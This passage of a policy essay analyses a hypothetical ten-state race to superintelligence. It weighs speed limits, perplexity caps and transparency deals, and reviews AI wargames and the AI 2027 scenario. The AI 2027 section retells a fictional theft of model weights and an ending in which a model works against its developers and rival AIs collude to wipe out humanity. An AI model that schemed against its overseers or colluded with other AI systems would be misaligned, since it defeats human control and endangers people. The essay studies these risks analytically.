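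*AI 2040* comes closest to dealing with A's discovery directly. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, a co-author, gave its first two principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox: governments should buy time by avoiding an intelligence explosion, and AI projects should stop hoarding secrets and practice "total research transparency". The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* explains that each side would let the other see all of its AI research.

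If the ten states did this, B would have A's method on the first day. They would also need to limit how they used it, or all ten would start working four times as fast. The race models described earlier suggest that states cut the most corners when they are nearly level and all know it, so transparency without a limit on speed could make things worse. A researcher could still keep a brilliant idea secret until it was ready to use.

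*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario's deal has no real decision procedures. This would be a bigger problem for ten governments than for two, because they would have to agree on what counts as too fast and who decides when to speed up. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo expressed regret that little of importance happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because a country that already follows such rules at home is more likely to get others to accept them.

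Another approach combines shared control with deterrence among several sovereign AGI powers. An international organization would hold most frontier compute in a few secure sites, and each member would keep the means to shut them down. A could use its method at scale only at those sites, where the others could stop it. But with ten members able to shut the sites down, one may well do so for selfish reasons. If each member had a 5% chance of doing so in a year, the work would stop at least once in 40% of years. Requiring three members to act together would cut this to about 1%, but two states that had correctly spotted a danger could then not shut the sites down on their own.

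In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for slowing AI down but rejects a general pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

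Suppose A works four times as fast because each new model helps build the next, and each cycle takes 60 days. Adding a 60-day wait to each cycle would cut A's pace from four to two, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 1.6. Evaluators inside A's laboratories would probably also learn about the method early. But A would keep the method, and B would still fall behind, though more slowly. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which would help preserve an American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

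OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its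 position. If A published such figures, a sudden improvement might reveal that it had made a discovery.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not capture what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. Laboratories could also game the measure, or stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

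Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov isn't sure that this would hold for closed models, or after a cap had led developers to focus on other methods. If A's method mainly improved reinforcement learning, a cap might hardly slow progress.

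Governments have so far agreed on much less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China didn't sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither initiative would require A to reveal its method.

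The next table shows A's estimated lead over B a year after the discovery, if A keeps to the agreement and B works at the old pace whenever it lacks the method.

| Agreement | Who has the method | A's pace | A's lead over B after a year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only the Paris Call | A | 4 | 36 months |
| Amodei's speed limit, with a 60-day wait | A, with evaluators watching | 2 | 12 months |
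| A perplexity cap that halves A's speed | A | 2 | 12 months |
| Research transparency, a joint project or shared data centers | All members | Whatever the members allow | 0 |

Once A has the discovery, it would be least willing to sign the agreements that would eliminate its lead over B. A would give up less under a speed limit, which would still give B time to search for the method on its own.

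### States that stay outside

An agreement among nine states could help the tenth, J. If the nine stopped advancing for a year and J didn't, J would close its twelve-month gap with the leader. The nine could reduce this risk by agreeing to resume work once any outsider came within three months of the leader. They would then have about nine months for safety work, provided they could tell how close J was.

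They could also deny chips to J. This would work well against a method that needs huge amounts of compute, as long as the states that control chip production belonged to the agreement. If the method needed only a few thousand chips, J would probably have enough already, and so would many countries outside the ten.

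## What happened when people played out such races

States may not calculate as coolly as the models assume, so it is useful to see what people do when they play the part of states. Prussian officers developed military war games in the late eighteenth century, and *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) proposed using the same method to study the future of AI. The best-documented games since then have one or two governments, sometimes with companies as separate teams, so they are closer to a contest between two states than to one among ten.

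### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) review 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. The teams develop AI, negotiate and can take hostile action, and facilitators decide the results. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", and when one deploys it, dice help settle how the game ends.

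Theft was "one of the most common things" in these games. Teams also reached international agreements and then broke them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the designers' finding that companies emphasized safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". A's government might therefore overestimate how careful its own laboratories were.

Avin and colleagues report that runners-up attacked "in quite a few games", but they give no count, and their example is a cyber operation. They say a runner-up would probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty protected its autonomy once the leader had deployed its AI. Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that followers would attack, but they overstate the finding when they write that runners-up "regularly" ended up in direct military conflict.

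The facilitators may have encouraged some of the attacks. A player who had controlled China in one game later recalled considering only anonymous cyberattacks until a facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force. China then invaded the United States. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 12-player game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That link is plausible, but the moderator introduced it, and the players had to plan around it.

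The designers tried adding more teams but dropped them. Ten teams would be hard to fit into an afternoon. If every pair talks privately for five minutes and no team is idle, one round of talks takes 15 minutes with four teams and 45 minutes with ten. The 43 games averaged about four and a half hours, so six rounds of talks among ten teams would leave no time for anything else.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

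RAND's exercises cover a single crisis rather than a whole race. Players act as senior American officials who learn of an alarming event and have two hours to agree on advice for the president. By late 2025, according to RAND's Girven, nine scenarios had been run a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

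*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to the ten-state race. The players first hear from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for help. The first message makes the United States a follower, and the second puts it in A's position. Neither message involves a theft, and nobody plays China, so China can't respond to what the Americans decide.

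Each run ended with advice to the president, so no side won or lost. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the players had the same briefing, so their disagreement came from what they believed about AGI. This supports the earlier argument that the danger of a preventive attack depends heavily on leaders' beliefs.

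Many players also wanted a quick way to check whether a claim to have reached AGI was true, which the government didn't have. A's rivals would need one too. The scenario's $200 billion is already dated, since it is less than a third of what Carnegie expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

Most of RAND's other published scenarios are less relevant. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here. It describes three exercises from 2026, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI crisis.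 The players had little leverage over a developer if an equally capable open-weight model was available. Each country played by itself, so the exercises can't show how the three would have dealt with one another.

### How China steals a model in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which helped shape *AI 2027*, the scenario forecast they published in April 2025. Players took roles such as the American president, China's leaders, the head of the leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. The forecast includes no tally of how the exercises ended, so readers can't tell how often players stole a model or went to war.

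In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its algorithmic research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese spies have been sending home OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights as well. Using an insider's administrator access, the thieves copy a different 4% of the model from each of 25 servers at the same time. A traffic-monitoring AI detects the transfer, but the thieves finish in under two hours.

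Each piece is about 100 gigabytes, so the whole model is 2.5 terabytes. Stealing it through a single connection limited to one megabit a second would take about 230 days. If each of the 25 servers had its own connection with that limit, the theft would take about nine days. The limit therefore has to cover the whole site, and an insider with enough access might be able to lift it.

The theft gives DeepCent an AI that can speed up its research, but no extra chips. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, so it can't run as many copies of the AI as OpenBrain. In March, OpenBrain also finishes Agent-3, which makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be without AI, the same speedup as A's method gives.

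Suppose that Agent-2 doubles DeepCent's pace (an invented figure) and OpenBrain works at four times the old pace for the next six months.

| After six months | Gap, in months of work at the old pace | Months DeepCent needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the theft | 24 | 24 |
| With the theft | 12 | 6 |

The theft halves the gap in work and cuts the time DeepCent needs to catch up by three quarters, but the gap is still growing. OpenBrain does in three months what would take twelve at the old pace, and three months is not far from the two-month gap the scenario gives for autumn 2027.

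The theft also makes the two governments more hostile to each other. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a hardened, isolated site. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. When OpenBrain's researchers later find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, the main argument for continuing is that China is close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the Americans carry on, and the American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal with each other and wipe out humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down, build a safer model and keep control. The first ending illustrates the earlier point that a successful theft can push the leader to cut corners on safety.

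| | *AI 2027* | The record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leader | One company | Several companies close together |
| China's lag | About six months before the theft | About three months for the best open-weight model, compared with public closed models |
| China's share of AI compute | 12% | About 10% of the compute added since 2022 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027 | Perhaps 2.5 to 3 times at Anthropic in October 2026 |
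| Security at the leading company | Can stop criminal gangs but not states | Probably around RAND's level 2 or 3 |
| Theft of a leading model's weights by a state | February 2027 | None publicly known |

The figure for Anthropic combines METR's estimate that the company is improving its models about twice as fast overall with Cotra's estimate of how much algorithmic progress that requires. Both estimates are uncertain, but if their central values are right, Anthropic is roughly on the scenario's schedule or slightly ahead.

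The date of the theft is still two months away, so its absence so far is weak evidence. A better test is whether China needs to steal weights to stay close. Through its own research and distillation, among other things, China has kept its best public models only a few months behind, without any known theft of that kind. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, Chinese companies could no longer distill them, and stealing the weights would become much more attractive.

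The scenario was least accurate in having a single leader. A later one from the same project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, has three American companies, with OpenBrain only about a month ahead of the other two. China has spies in all the leading companies and steals Agent-2, as in the earlier scenario. If three companies are nearly level, a thief can choose the one with the worst security. In the ten-state race, J could likewise steal from B once B had the method, even if A's defenses held.

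### What the games are evidence for

Forty-three games are too few to estimate probabilities precisely. If runners-up had attacked in ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate would run from about 13% to 38%. Even if all six runs of RAND's exercise produced the same advice, that would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. These ranges describe only what similar players would do in the same game. More runs would narrow them but would not show whether real governments behave that way.

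The designers usually decide how powerful the discovery is. In Intelligence Rising, deploying radically transformative AI can end the game, so a team that is about to lose has little reason to hold back forces for later. A real government would have to face the consequences of an attack, including nuclear retaliation. Researchers could measure the effect of this rule by running the same game twice with similar players, once with a decisive discovery and once with a discovery that the others can copy within a year. If runners-up attacked much less often in the second version, the rule would explain many of the attacks.

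People in charge of a game can also reject a result they don't like. According to two Japanese officers who wrote about it after the war, an umpire in a May 1942 rehearsal for the attack on Midway ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the number to one, then let that carrier take part in the game's next operation. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle a month later.

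Some designers now let an AI make such rulings. According to its rules, *Contrary Research Retreat*, a game set in the world of *AI 2027*, involves no dice or luck, and an AI game master reads every team's moves and decides what happens. The rules also list the theft of the weights among the events of early 2027, so a theft in this game isn't further evidence that one is likely. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns that when language models play or referee open-ended games, they determine both what a side attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. He argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now the games are best used to find flaws in the AI.

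Human players bring their own biases. They know the game is about a dangerous AI race, and many have come because they already worry about one. They can also take risks that a president wouldn't, because nobody dies in a game. Published games may not be typical either. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organized a White House simulation of an AI arms race with China in 2022, but its results are classified. The players in that simulation may have been much closer to the people who would make the real decisions.

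A game with two governments also leaves out most of what ten states would add, because there is no other follower that the only follower could wait to see act, resell a stolen method to or form a coalition with. We therefore can't learn from these games whether nine followers would be more dangerous to A than one.

Games like these are good at revealing choices that nobody had thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that no analyst, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent may think of one. A single game can be enough to show that a surprising move is possible. RAND's players discovered that they couldn't check a company's claim to have reached AGI, and a government could start working now on ways to check such claims. The attacks in Intelligence Rising suggest another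 omission, which is that the runners-up had no promise about what would happen to them after the leader deployed its AI. The ten states could start negotiating such a promise before anyone makes the discovery.
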